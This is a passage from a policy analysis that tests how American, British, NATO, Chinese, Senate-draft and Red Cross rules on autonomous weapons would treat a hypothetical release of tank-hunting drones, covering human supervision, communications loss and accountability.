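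| British policy (2022 and 2024) | Human involvement that suits the context, possibly through limits set before launch | Whether an hour is suitable, and which commander decides |
| NATO principles (2021) | Lawful use, a clearly responsible person, and a means of deactivation | Which person, and from which country |
| Chinese position (2022) | Constant human control and the ability to suspend the drones at any time | The status of a weapon that is neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" |
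| Red Cross proposal | Limits on targets, time and place, no civilians present, and timely human intervention | How long and how large the limits should be |

Under the American directive, the drones are autonomous weapons because "any armoured vehicle" is a class of target, not a specific group. No exception applies, because nobody is supervising them and they are not defending anything. The battalion commander can't approve them himself, even in an emergency. If the Pentagon has approved them for open country and he sends them over a town, he may be exceeding that approval, which the combatant commander is supposed to prevent.

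The commander could avoid the review by changing his order. If a scout had just seen a column of nine tanks and the commander sent the drones after that column, he could argue that they were semi-autonomous, although the risk to a passing ambulance would be the same. The argument gets weaker the longer the drones search, but the directive does not specify when it stops being valid.

The Senate's draft is hardest to apply when a drone has no communications link. Read strictly, its requirements for supervision and intervention would forbid release without one. The committee probably did not intend that, since it wants the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons, and jamming is one of the main reasons for having them. Read more loosely, the draft would require a drone to have these features and use them whenever it has a link. The final law would need to specify which reading applies so that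 commanders under fire do not have to guess.

China's rules produce an odder result, in which the drones are neither "unacceptable" nor "acceptable". They avoid the first label because they distinguish tanks from other vehicles and do not learn during the flight, and they miss the second because nobody can suspend them. The Red Cross proposal is the only one that would fairly clearly forbid the release, since nobody could intervene in time. Shortening the search to ten minutes would greatly reduce the danger but would not change that result, which suggests that the proposal needs a rule for brief searches in empty country.

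If one of the drones hits an ambulance, the directive requires the battalion commander who authorised the attack to have used "appropriate care". He can reply that the Pentagon approved the drone, that his brigade did not tell him about the ambulance, and that no rule set a shorter limit. An investigator would then need to know why he set the limit at an hour. Neither the directive nor the Senate's draft would require him to record his reason, though the draft would require a record of how the drone selected the ambulance.
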